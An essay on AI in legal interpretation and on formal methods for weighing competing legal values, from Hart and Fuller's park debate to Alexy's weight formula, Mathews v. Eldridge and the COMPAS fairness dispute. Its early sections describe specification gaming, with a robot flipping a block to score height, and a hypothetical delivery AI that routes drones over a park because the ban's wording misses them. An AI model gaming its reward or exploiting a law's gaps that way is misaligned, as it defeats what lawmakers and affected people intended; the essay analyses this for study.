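# Whether AI systems can balance competing legal values, and how they can defeat the purpose of a law

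## Rules, purposes and the three roles of AI in law

Legislatures write statutes in general terms, about drivers or landlords or vehicles, and somebody later has to decide what those terms mean for a particular driver or vehicle. Judges do this in court disputes. Officials do it far more often, each time they grant a permit or issue a fine, and ordinary people and companies do it whenever they work out what they may lawfully do. AI systems now take part in all of this work, which raises two problems. First, legal decision-makers often have to weigh conflicting aims, such as efficiency, rights and justice to the person in the case, and it is unclear whether a machine can do this. Second, legislatures rely on people to respect a statute's purpose as well as its wording, and a machine that pursues a measurable target may satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose.

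### The ban on vehicles in a park

For almost seventy years, legal theorists have used one invented rule, "no vehicles in the park," to argue about the words and purposes of laws. The letter of a law is what its words require in their ordinary or technical meaning. The purpose of a law, which lawyers also call its intent or spirit, is the result lawmakers meant it to bring about or prevent.

The rule comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) argued that general words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate through rules. A car is plainly a vehicle, but there is also a "penumbra" of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Logic can't settle these cases, because deduction starts only after someone has decided whether roller skates count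 as a vehicle. Someone has to take responsibility for that decision, and Hart accepted that in debatable cases it rests on some idea of what the law ought to be. The example probably derives from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) traces the example to that case.

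Lon Fuller of Harvard attacked the idea of a core in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that people exclude a noisy car without hesitation because it would defeat any purpose they can imagine for the ban, such as quiet or the safety of walkers. He then imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal as a memorial, and neighbours who find it ugly and invoke the ban. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the ban covers this one without asking what the ban is for.

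Fuller added a second case, in which a statute imposes a five-dollar fine on anyone who sleeps in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train nods off sitting upright. Another man has brought a blanket and pillow and settled in for the night, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep, so only the passenger has slept. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and let the passenger go would be unfaithful to the law, and he plainly expected the answer to be no.

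Schauer thinks the station is the better example. A truck fixed to a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, so a reader can avoid the conflict between the rule's letter and its purpose, but sleep is a physiological state and the passenger was asleep. He also objects that Fuller's memorial is a puzzle only because "vehicle" already means something before anyone asks about purpose. Nobody would invoke the ban against a bed of poppies planted in memory of the dead. That seems right, since letter and purpose could never conflict if the words had no meaning apart from the purpose. But Hart's own list gives Fuller some support. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell points out that a bicycle fits the dictionary meaning of "vehicle". If Hart hesitated over it, he may have been unconsciously considering what kind of park it was.

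Hart later conceded that a legal system could use purpose instead of language to draw the line between core and margin, but not that it must. Schauer makes a serious case for sometimes keeping to a rule's words even when the result is bad. He argues that an occasional bad result is worth accepting to deny judges, bureaucrats and police officers the power to rewrite a rule whenever they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they know better. This argument is just as strong when the official is a machine.

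### Rules, standards and principles

"No vehicles" is a rule in the strict sense, since it fixes the outcome in advance. The town could instead have put up a sign saying "no unreasonable disturbance", which is a standard because it leaves the outcome to be judged in each case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost and timing. A rule usually costs more to write, because the lawmaker must decide beforehand what is allowed. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict how a court will apply it. A rule therefore costs less overall when the same situation comes up thousands of times.

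Some subjects suit rules for a different reason, which *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), illustrates with killing. Very little can outweigh the protection of life, so lawmakers can forbid killing outright and list a few exceptions such as self-defence. They cannot do the same for carelessness. The law of negligence requires "due care", which combines two competing demands. People should take precautions that avert substantial harm, but the precautions should not sacrifice too much else that matters. Stopping to look and listen at a crossing is usually a trivial delay, but it is a serious one if the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital.

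A principle, by contrast, gives a reason for deciding one way, but other reasons can outweigh it. The usual example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. As Schauer stresses, the majority and the dissent agreed that the statute on wills, taken literally, gave the property to the murderer. The majority still refused it to him, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. That principle has no fixed range, and courts often let people keep what they gained by some lesser wrong, but it had enough weight to decide Palmer's case.

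### Weighing aims and keeping to the purpose

Writers have added many more examples to the park hypothetical since 1958. Schlag's *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) mentions an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair. Suppose that the town passed the ban for the sake of quiet, and that an ambulance crew needs to drive in, siren on, to reach someone who has collapsed. Both the rule's words and its purpose would keep the ambulance out, because it is a vehicle and its siren destroys the quiet. The reason to let it in is that a person's safety matters more than an undisturbed afternoon. Letting it in for that reason is balancing, which means deciding a case by comparing how much each of several competing aims would gain or lose. (Courts that review limits on rights have a structured test for this, called proportionality.) Hart and Fuller differed on how far judges may go in this direction. Schauer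 believes that Hart would have resisted letting a judge override both a rule's words and its purpose for the sake of some broader value, and that Fuller would have been more willing.

Now suppose that a man carries a large loudspeaker into the park and plays music until dark. A loudspeaker is not a vehicle, so he has obeyed the wording of the ban, but he has destroyed the quiet it was meant to protect. Anyone who knows the ban's purpose can see that the music defeats it, without any delicate weighing of values. The question is whether people will keep to the purpose when the wording leaves them free to ignore it.

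*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the difficulty in terms of proxies. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for an aim that can't be measured directly or written down in full, and "vehicle" is a proxy for whatever the town wanted to protect. A rule is underinclusive when its proxy misses conduct the rule was meant to prevent, like the loudspeaker. It is overinclusive when the proxy covers conduct the rule was not meant to prevent, like the memorial truck. Some mismatch is worth tolerating. A limit of 55 miles an hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". Other mismatches are harmful. On a literal reading, the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break a website's terms of service, and prosecutors brought such cases before the courts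 narrowed the statute. A rule can also be underinclusive and overinclusive at once. Teaching notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) set out a critic's example in which a definition based on the wrong features allows helicopters to land in the park but keeps wheelchairs out.

The case of a child's electric toy car shows how following a law's purpose can require weighing values. According to Hart's chapter, lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete. The town that banned cars had decided that peace was worth more than the convenience of driving through, but nobody had considered whether it was also worth more than children's pleasure in their toys. Even a perfect record of what the town had in mind would therefore not give a machine the answer. When the first toy car appears, someone has to choose between those interests, and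 the choice makes the law's purpose more definite.

### Judge, administrator, regulated actor

An AI system can have three roles in relation to a statute. It may act as a judge, or as an adviser who suggests rulings to a human judge. In the park example, it would decide or advise whether the ambulance driver's fine should stand. This role mostly involves weighing competing values, because the cases that reach court tend to be those in which both sides have reasonable arguments.

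As an administrator, the system applies the statute to everyone. For example, a camera at the park gate might recognise vehicles and issue fines. Its designers must define "vehicle" in terms that software can detect, so they decide whether toy cars and wheelchairs count months before anyone arrives with one. Legislatures have long delegated such choices to human agencies. Hart describes statutes that demand a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work and leave an official body to specify what that means for each industry, often after an inquiry at which the industry can object. The camera's designers might set its detection threshold without such an inquiry.

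The system may also be the regulated actor. For example, a delivery company might use software to plan routes that are subject to the ban. The legal duty will normally fall on the company, but the software picks the path. If flying machines do not count as "vehicles" under the ban, software that searches for the fastest lawful delivery may well send drones low over the lawn. One product can fill more than one of these roles, since a court and a delivery company can license the same model.

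### How the systems learn

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the settings slightly to make the fragment that came next more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, on text that can include statutes, judgments and arguments about both, the program can continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, improvements in capability increasingly come from refinements after the initial training.

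Much of that further training uses reinforcement learning. The system tries many outputs, a scoring procedure gives each a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to show the system a correct answer. The score may come from an automatic test, points in a game or people's ratings, and the result depends on how well it measures what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Researchers call this kind of result specification gaming or reward hacking.

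The height of that face was a proxy for a stacked block, much as a ban on "vehicles" is a proxy for a quiet park. The two kinds of training can therefore conflict, because a language model may have learned fairly well from its training text what a parking by-law is for, while reinforcement learning may still reward it for results that ignore that purpose.

### Three ways for a law to fail

The simplest way a law can fail is that somebody misreads it. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, separates two steps in applying a law, using the example of a woman who rides a scooter into a park where vehicles are banned. A court first interprets the ban, then uses that interpretation to judge what she did. A camera at the park gate can go wrong at either step, by using a bad definition of "vehicle" or by applying a good definition to a blurred picture. An appeal or a better camera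 can correct these errors.

A law also fails when people break it, for example by driving a car across the grass at night with the number plate covered. The remedy in that case is enforcement, and the offender's need to hide shows that the rule has some effect on behaviour.

The third failure involves no error or offence. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down on their target before completing a circuit. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an object is not "in orbit" until it has completed one, so the missiles complied with the treaty but still let the Soviet Union strike from space and avoid American early-warning radar. The two governments agreed on better wording in 1979.

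A law can fail in its purpose even when nobody is looking for a gap in it. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to control digital copying of music, but wrote it around digital tape recorders, with a definition that left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. The Rio, an early MP3 player, copied its music from those drives. A federal appeals court held that the Act's plain words did not cover the Rio, though it acknowledged that this reading would leave the Act with little effect. When a law fails this way, there is no offender to punish and no mistake to correct on appeal, so either a court has to stretch the words or lawmakers have to write new ones.

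Skill at weighing values would not protect a law from this kind of failure. A capable model asked for advice about the ambulance may explain very well why safety outweighs quiet. If the same model runs deliveries and is rewarded for parcels per hour, nobody is asking it to weigh anything, and its understanding of the ban may only help it find what the ban fails to cover. Loyalty to a statute's purpose does not guarantee good weighing either. A gatekeeper devoted to the quiet of the park would stop both the man with the loudspeaker and the ambulance.

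## How legal balancing works and how it has been put into formulas

Applying a legal rule is a kind of deduction, which the German legal theorist Alexy (2003) illustrates with murder in *On Balancing and Subsumption*. German law punishes murder with life imprisonment. Killing treacherously is murder, and exploiting a victim's unsuspecting and defenceless state is treacherous. Someone who kills a sleeping person exploits that state. Once a court accepts each of these steps, the sentence follows by logic, and a computer could check the reasoning. Balancing begins when two legal aims both apply and point to opposite results, as when a court lets the ambulance into the park despite the ban.

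### The four steps in the German tobacco case

Constitutional courts in much of the world use the proportionality test to balance competing values. A court asks whether a measure that limits a right has a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable (it advances the aim at least a little), and whether it is necessary (no less restrictive measure would work as well). If the measure passes, the court asks whether the harm to the right outweighs the value of the aim.

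All four steps appear in *Warnhinweise für Tabakerzeugnisse* (1997), a ruling of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). Five tobacco companies challenged an ordinance on cigarette packs. Besides a general health warning, each pack had to state either that smoking causes cancer or that it causes heart and vascular disease. The warning had to follow words attributing it to the European Community's health ministers and fill at least 4 per cent of one broad side.

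The court first had to decide which right was at stake. The companies complained that the state was forcing them to express an opinion they rejected. The judges answered that the packs plainly attributed the warning to the ministers, and cited the companies' own survey, whose commentary reported that about 90 per cent of smokers thought the manufacturers had nothing to do with the warning's content. The court therefore tested the warnings mainly against the freedom to carry on a trade rather than freedom of expression.

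The judges readily accepted the aim, since protecting people from proven and serious dangers to health is a normal task of government. Suitability was harder to establish, because packs already carried general warnings and German cigarette consumption had still risen by about 3 per cent in 1994, to 131.1 billion. The court replied that the legislature was entitled to believe that consumption would otherwise have risen further. Laws rarely fail such a lenient test. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* describes one that did, which required falconers to pass a shooting examination before they could get a falconry licence.

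To dispute necessity, the companies pointed to the rules on hazardous substances, which used the milder phrase "can cause cancer". The court found those rules harsher overall because they also required a skull and crossbones and the word "toxic". The other realistic options, such as a ban on advertising or on vending machines, would have hurt the companies more. Alexy's example of a law that failed this step is a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, which shoppers might have mistaken for chocolate. The ban failed because a label would have protected shoppers equally well.

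The judges dealt with the last step in a short paragraph. The companies could still advertise and sell their cigarettes, and the warning only gave buyers medical information they ought to have anyway, so the burden was obviously reasonable.

Only this last step is balancing in the strict sense. If a measure fails on suitability or necessity, the state could have avoided the burden it imposes without giving anything up, so a court can reject it without deciding how much health matters compared with trade. Those two steps depend largely on facts and predictions. In the last step, the burden is unavoidable, and somebody has to decide whether it is worth bearing.

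### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy holds that the last step has a definite structure. The more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He writes this as a fraction:

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \times W_i \times R_i}{I_j \times W_j \times R_j}$$

The top line describes the right that the measure limits, and the bottom line describes the aim that it serves. *I* is the intensity of interference. On the top line, this is how badly the measure hurts the right. On the bottom line, it is how badly the aim would suffer if the state dropped the measure. *W* is abstract weight, a principle's importance apart from any particular case. Life, for example, has a greater abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.

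If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is unconstitutional. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, the two sides are tied, and Alexy leaves the legislature free to adopt the measure or not. He grades intensity and abstract weight as light, moderate or serious, with the values 1, 2 and 4. Reliability counts as 1 for an assumption that is certain, ½ for one that is plausible, and ¼ for one that is merely not evidently false.

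Alexy treats the duty to print warnings as a light interference with the companies' trade (1) and the danger to health as serious (4). If the abstract weights are equal and the facts certain, the result is 1/4, and the warnings are easily justified. But certainty is probably too strong an assumption, because sales were rising despite earlier warnings. If it is only plausible that the new warnings help, the denominator falls to 4 × ½ = 2 and the result is 1/2. If the claim that they help is merely not evidently false, the denominator falls to 4 × ¼ = 1 and the two sides tie.

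The warnings would also survive a tie between the harm to the right and the gain, but only by convention. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that a measure is usually defined as disproportionate only if the harm to the right outweighs the gain. If a court instead required the state to prove a net gain, the warnings would fail on the same numbers.

To show that the method also works for interests that can't be counted the way health risks and sales can, Alexy applies it to a dispute over insults. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious burden on free expression, since the fear of paying damages could change how the staff worked. The first insult was part of a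 running joke in which the magazine gave several people mock birth names, and the court considered the harm to the officer moderate at most. That gives 4/2 = 2, so the magazine did not have to pay damages for it. The court considered the second insult humiliating and the harm serious, which gives 4/4 = 1, and it upheld the damages for that insult.

The arithmetic is simple in both halves of that case. The difficult part was deciding that one insult was moderate and the other serious, which the judges did by looking at the context of the joke and at what the word "cripple" conveys about a disabled person. Alexy makes the same point in answering the charge that he reduces law to calculation. He says each number stands for a proposition, such as "the interference with free expression is serious", which lawyers have to defend by argument. He also denies that anyone could measure intensity on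 a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

Other scholars doubt that the formula describes what courts do. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's account only partly fits the German court's decisions, and fits worst when the court strikes down a statute. *Una vez más* accepts his principles of balancing as limits on a decision-maker's discretion, but rejects his mathematical formulation of them and proposes a different equation.

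### When the choice of scale decides the case

The values 1, 2 and 4 are a choice. When one right is weighed against one aim and everything else is equal, this choice does not affect the result, because "serious" outweighs "moderate" whether the numbers are 4 and 2 or 3 and 2. It can affect the result when several interests are on the same side.

Suppose a city bans a night-time march. The ban seriously interferes with freedom of assembly, but allowing the march would do moderate harm to each of two other interests, residents' sleep and local traders' income. Alexy notes that his formula needs further work when more than two principles are involved. The obvious extension is to add the two moderate harms.

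| Values for light, moderate, serious | Harm to assembly | Harm to sleep and income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | The ban stands |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 | The ban falls |

All three scales rank light, moderate and serious in the same order, and the facts are identical in each row. Whether the ban is constitutional depends entirely on how much worse "serious" is than "moderate", which the grades alone do not show.

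Multiplying scores is less sensitive than adding them to the choice of numbers. If every factor in the formula uses a scale that grows by a constant multiple, the size of that multiple never changes which side wins, because multiplying the factors only adds up the steps on each side. Scales with equal steps, such as 1, 2, 3, lack this protection. The German court's cannabis decision shows the difference. The judges upheld the criminal ban on cannabis although they found the legislature's factual assumptions only "maintainable", which Alexy scores as ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which scores 4, the bottom of the fraction is 4 × ½ = 2. The ban survives only if the top is no more than 2, so Alexy infers that the court must have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty. The formula is useful here because it reveals a commitment that critics of the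 decision can attack. But if "serious" scores 3 instead of 4, the bottom is only 1.5, and the same reasoning commits the court to the much less believable view that a criminal prohibition is a light interference.

Alexy defends doubling with the example of a life sentence for throwing a cigar stub into the street, using a scale refined to nine grades. The weight of the prisoner's freedom comes to 256 if values double at each grade, but only 8 if they rise in equal steps and are subtracted instead of divided. He prefers the larger figure because he thinks the power of a right grows faster than the interference with it. That is a plausible moral view, but tripling would express it too, and the example doesn't help in choosing between doubling and tripling, since the sentence is impermissible on every scale.

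The same moral view can lead to different kinds of answer, depending on the formula used to express it. Suppose that an archive must decide what share *s* of its court files to open, and that the benefit of public access equals *s*. If the loss of privacy is 0.8*s*, the net gain is 0.2*s* and the archive should open everything. If the loss grows faster, say as *s*², the net gain is *s* − *s*², which is greatest when the archive opens half. Doubling the weight of privacy in this second formula lowers the best share to a quarter. The straight-line formula favors opening everything or nothing, while the curved one favors a compromise, so whoever chooses the formula has already settled a good deal of the dispute.

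### Mathews v. Eldridge and the price of a mistake

American courts weigh efficiency against fair procedure with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. Eldridge had received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. A state agency concluded from medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire that he could work again, and his payments stopped. The law allowed him a hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first.

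According to Constitutional Law Reporter, the Court considered three factors before ruling against him: the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away (and the probable value of extra safeguards), and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The three factors can be combined in a calculation. Suppose that a wrongly stopped benefit costs the claimant 6,000 dollars, and that an extra review, at 200 dollars a case, would cut the rate of wrongful decisions from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The review would prevent an expected loss of 0.06 × 6,000 = 360 dollars per case. This is more than the 200 dollars the review costs, so the government should provide it. If the review cut the error rate by only three percentage points, it would prevent a loss of 180 dollars and would not be worth its cost.

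A federal appeals court reasoned in this way about towing, in a ruling available on Justia. The judges concluded that notice and a hearing before each tow would bring very small benefits, because police officers seldom make mistakes about whether a car is illegally parked and a mistake costs the owner little. They also considered the drawbacks, which went beyond the expense of the notices and hearings.

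For disability benefits, each figure in the calculation is open to dispute. According to the opinion, which LSU Law reproduces, estimates of how often the agency's decisions were reversed ran from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of those appealed at one stage. Claimants could submit new evidence at any point, so a reversal did not necessarily mean the earlier decision was wrong, and the error rate, the most important figure in the calculation, remained unknown.

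The figure of 6,000 is no easier to defend. A claimant who eventually won received full back pay, so the money was delayed rather than lost. The Court acknowledged that the wait exceeded a year, but thought a disabled worker would probably need the money less than someone on welfare. Justice Brennan's dissent described how, because of the delay, the bank had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and their furniture had been repossessed, so the parents and children slept in one bed. Back pay does not undo these harms, and a calculation would leave them out unless someone had thought to include them.

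The cost side can change just as easily. The majority worried that benefits would continue while claimants waited for a hearing. Suppose the review takes two months, payments of 500 dollars a month continue in the meantime, and the agency was right to stop nine claims in ten. The government then pays an average of 900 dollars per case to people who were not entitled to it. Adding that to the 200 makes the review cost more than it is worth. *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge*, an interactive model from Wolfram, allows for both kinds of mistake, but the user has to enter a price for each.

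A calculation of this kind also omits the value of being heard. A claimant who loses after putting her case to an official in person has been heard in a way that one who loses by letter has not, even if the two decisions are equally accurate. The Court wrote that cost alone "is not a controlling weight", and described the essence of due process as notice of the case against a person and a chance to answer it. Its best argument for counting cost was also about fairness, because funds for welfare programmes are limited and money spent on protecting undeserving claimants may leave less for deserving ones.

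### Rankings drawn from past cases

Both methods described so far require a person to put a number on each value. Researchers in AI and law have tried to avoid this by working out from decided cases which values courts rank above others. Early case-comparison programs described each dispute as a list of factors, meaning features that favour one side. In 1993, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner argued that these programs left out something essential, the purpose that makes a factor matter to judges. They based their argument on a group of old property cases about wild animals.

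In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The New York court found for Pierson, because Post had never possessed the fox, and a clear rule of possession prevents endless quarrels. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707), a man kept a decoy pond on his own land and caught ducks for a living until a neighbour fired guns to frighten them away. The pond owner won, although he did not possess the ducks either. In *Young v. Hitchens* (1844), a fisherman had almost closed his net round a shoal when a rival slipped through the gap and took the fish, and the court let the rival keep them.

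Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor turned this idea into a general method in 2003. They link each factor to the value it serves. Lack of possession favours the defendant and serves legal certainty, while earning a living favours whoever is doing it and serves productive work. Each decision is then evidence of how the values rank. In *Keeble*, the duck-catcher won without possession, which suggests that productive work outranks certainty. *Young* fits this ranking. Both fishermen were earning a living, so their livelihoods cancel out and the defendant wins on certainty.

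Suppose a professional fisherman is closing her net at sea when a man on holiday darts in and takes the fish for fun. If productive work outranks certainty, she wins. But the duck-catcher was also on his own land, so perhaps he won only because work and property together outweighed certainty. This second theory explains all three old cases just as well, but under it the fisherman loses, because nobody owns the sea and so the rule in *Pierson* applies. Bench-Capon and Sartor compare rival theories by criteria such as how much each explains and how simple it is. Those criteria are sensible, but simplicity is a weak reason for deciding the fisherman's case, especially against her.

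A ranking also contains no amounts. It can place productive work above certainty, but it can't show whether a trivial gain in productivity would justify a lot of confusion about who owns what.

### Rules that give way to stronger rules

Once somebody has settled on a ranking, a programmer can encode it in defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. In the park, one rule keeps vehicles out, a second admits ambulances on an emergency call, and a priority places the second above the first. Told only that a vehicle has arrived, the program concludes that the vehicle must stay out. If it is then told that the vehicle is an ambulance on an emergency call, it withdraws that conclusion. Ordinary deductive logic cannot do this, because adding facts never removes a conclusion that already follows.

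Some priorities require no balancing. Lawyers have long held that a higher law overrides a lower one, a later law an earlier one, and a specific law a general one. A program can apply the first two rules by comparing ranks and dates, and the third would often let the ambulance in. Other priorities have to come from balancing, and *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of it. In case-by-case balancing, the court decides only the dispute in front of it. In definitional balancing, it also states a rule about when the same solution will apply again.

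A judge who cancels this ambulance driver's fine without stating a rule is balancing case by case. If she instead announces that emergency vehicles on a call may enter, she is balancing definitionally, and a programmer can encode her rule. But cases she did not consider will arise, such as a fire engine on its way to a drill. In the *Titanic* case, a rule that satirists need not pay for insults would have worked for the first insult but not the second.

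Ferrigno and colleagues apply these ideas to the European Union's AI Act, which requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk AI system. Their method lists the situations in which the system might operate. For each one, an assessor records which rights the system would promote or demote, and ranks those rights. The logic then selects the highest-ranked right that the system does not demote. In their example, a developer responds to a deadly pandemic by training a system on clinical data without the patients' consent. Privacy ranks first and public health second, but the system demotes privacy, so the logic selects public health.

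That selection does not show whether the system is acceptable overall, so Ferrigno and colleagues add a score. In a list of *y* rights, the right in position *x* is worth *y*/*x*. The score adds the values of the selected rights and subtracts those of the demoted rights. In the pandemic example, public health adds 2/2 = 1 and the loss of privacy subtracts 2/1 = 2, for a total of −1. With public health ranked first, the total becomes 2 − 1 = +1. The verdict on the same system therefore depends on which right is ranked first. Elsewhere in the chapter, they suggest that health should come before data protection when lives are at risk.

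The fractions also assume that the first right is worth exactly twice as much as the second, however long the list is, so one loss of the first cancels two successes for the second. Ferrigno and colleagues offer the score as a heuristic, and it may be good enough for comparing several designs of one system. But it ignores how seriously a right is affected. A system that exposes one patient's postcode and a system that publishes everyone's medical history are both scored only as demoting privacy, whereas Alexy's formula would at least require someone to rate the first interference as light and the second as serious.

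### What a person has to supply

Programs can help with this work by applying thousands of priorities without omitting any, finding every ranking that fits a body of past decisions, and showing a court what its ruling on cannabis implies about its view of liberty. They can also rerun a decision on several scales and warn the user when the result changes, which would have caught the problem with the banned demonstration.

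The German judges could not have used any of these methods to establish that the tobacco warnings concerned trade and not expression, though the rest of the analysis depended on it. Lawsky's *Law and Flexible Formalizations* explains that a computer version of a tax statute need not define an ambiguous word such as "gift". It can leave a blank for the amount, and the taxpayer has to work out what counts from the instructions or other guidance. The ratings "light", "moderate" and "serious" are blanks of the same kind. A designer could have a language model fill them in, though how well such models handle proportionality would have to be tested. The model would then be making the legal judgment, leaving only the division to the formula.

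## Whether competing legal values can be weighed by calculation

Many lawyers and philosophers would object to letting a machine assign ratings such as "light" and "serious", however well it did the arithmetic. Some of their arguments, if sound, would show that no machine can weigh legal values. Others would show only that a machine should not decide the case, even if it could weigh the values well.

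### Values without a common unit

In 1988, Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court complained that scales are the wrong image for how judges balance interests. His colleagues had weighed the burden that an Ohio law placed on interstate trade against Ohio's interest in helping its residents sue out-of-state companies. Scalia called the two interests "incommensurate" and compared the task to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy" (quoted in Duncan, 2009, *Scalia on Balancing Tests*).

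In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equal. Suppose a judge must either close a trial to protect a witness's privacy or keep it open to the press, and after careful thought considers neither option better. Someone then improves the open trial slightly by letting the witness use a side entrance. If the two original options were equal, this improvement would make the open trial better, so if the judge still considers neither better, the original options were not equal.

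With any two numbers, by contrast, either one is larger or they are equal, and adding even the smallest amount to one of them breaks a tie. A program that gives each option a single exact score will therefore produce a winner or a perfect tie even in cases where there is neither.

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives the best reply, distinguishing the lack of a common unit from the impossibility of comparing. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, so people can compare composers with sculptors. If that sculptor is replaced by a slightly better one, and so on up to Michelangelo, no single small step seems able to make the comparison impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and she calls them "on a par", a relation different from better, worse and equal.

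Ranking values does not require a unit of measurement. Mineralogists ranked the hardness of stones by testing which stone scratches which, and anyone can see that ten years in prison matter more than the ten minutes a court would save by not hearing a witness. A program can also accommodate Raz's point if it reruns the decision on several scales and reports that neither option is better whenever the result depends on the scale. Alexy's three grades have a similar but cruder effect, because a small improvement rarely moves an interference from "serious" to "moderate", though when one does, that trivial change decides the case.

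If neither option is better, somebody still has to choose, and Scalia seems to have cared mostly about who chooses. Duncan notes that in a later case, on gun rights, Scalia attacked a colleague's balancing test as "judge-empowering", which is a complaint about human judges.

### Fairness demands that exclude each other

Sometimes no decision can meet every demand, and the best-known proof of this arose from a dispute about COMPAS. This program uses criminal records and an interview to rate, from one to ten, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, compares the ratings of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people with no new arrest, the program had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or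 high risk. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

The company behind COMPAS, equivant (then called Northpointe), accused the reporters of statistical errors in its *Response to ProPublica* and defended a different test of fairness, predictive parity, which requires a high-risk rating to be equally reliable for each group. COMPAS roughly passes this test, since 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants it rated medium or high risk were arrested again. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores and colleagues, also concluded that the reporters had not shown racial bias. The reporters replied in *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the gap in false alarms grew when they moved the cut-off as the company had suggested.

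Both sides could be right about their own figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures they were using obey a single equation:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program wrongly labels high risk, and *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it wrongly labels low risk. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.

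The equation follows from counting. If half of a group of 1,000 people will reoffend and a program misses 40 per cent of reoffenders, it correctly labels 300 of the 500 as high-risk. If that label is right 60 per cent of the time, the program must have labelled 500 people in total, including 200 who will not reoffend. Those 200 are among 500 non-reoffenders, so the false-alarm rate is 40 per cent. In a second group of 1,000, 30 per cent will reoffend. With the same miss rate and reliability, the program correctly labels 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly labels 120 other people. This group has 700 non-reoffenders, so its false-alarm rate is only 17 per cent.

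The designers can make any two of the three measures equal for these groups, but a gap then appears in the remaining one.

| Equal for both groups | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (60%) and misses (40%) | 40% false alarms | 17% false alarms |
| Reliability (60%) and false alarms (17%) | 74% misses | 40% misses |
| False alarms (40%) and misses (40%) | 60% reliability | 39% reliability |

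In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so any score equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal errors of one kind or the other.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability of reoffending in both groups, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. Scores can meet all three only if they predict perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. They can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two situations nearly holds.

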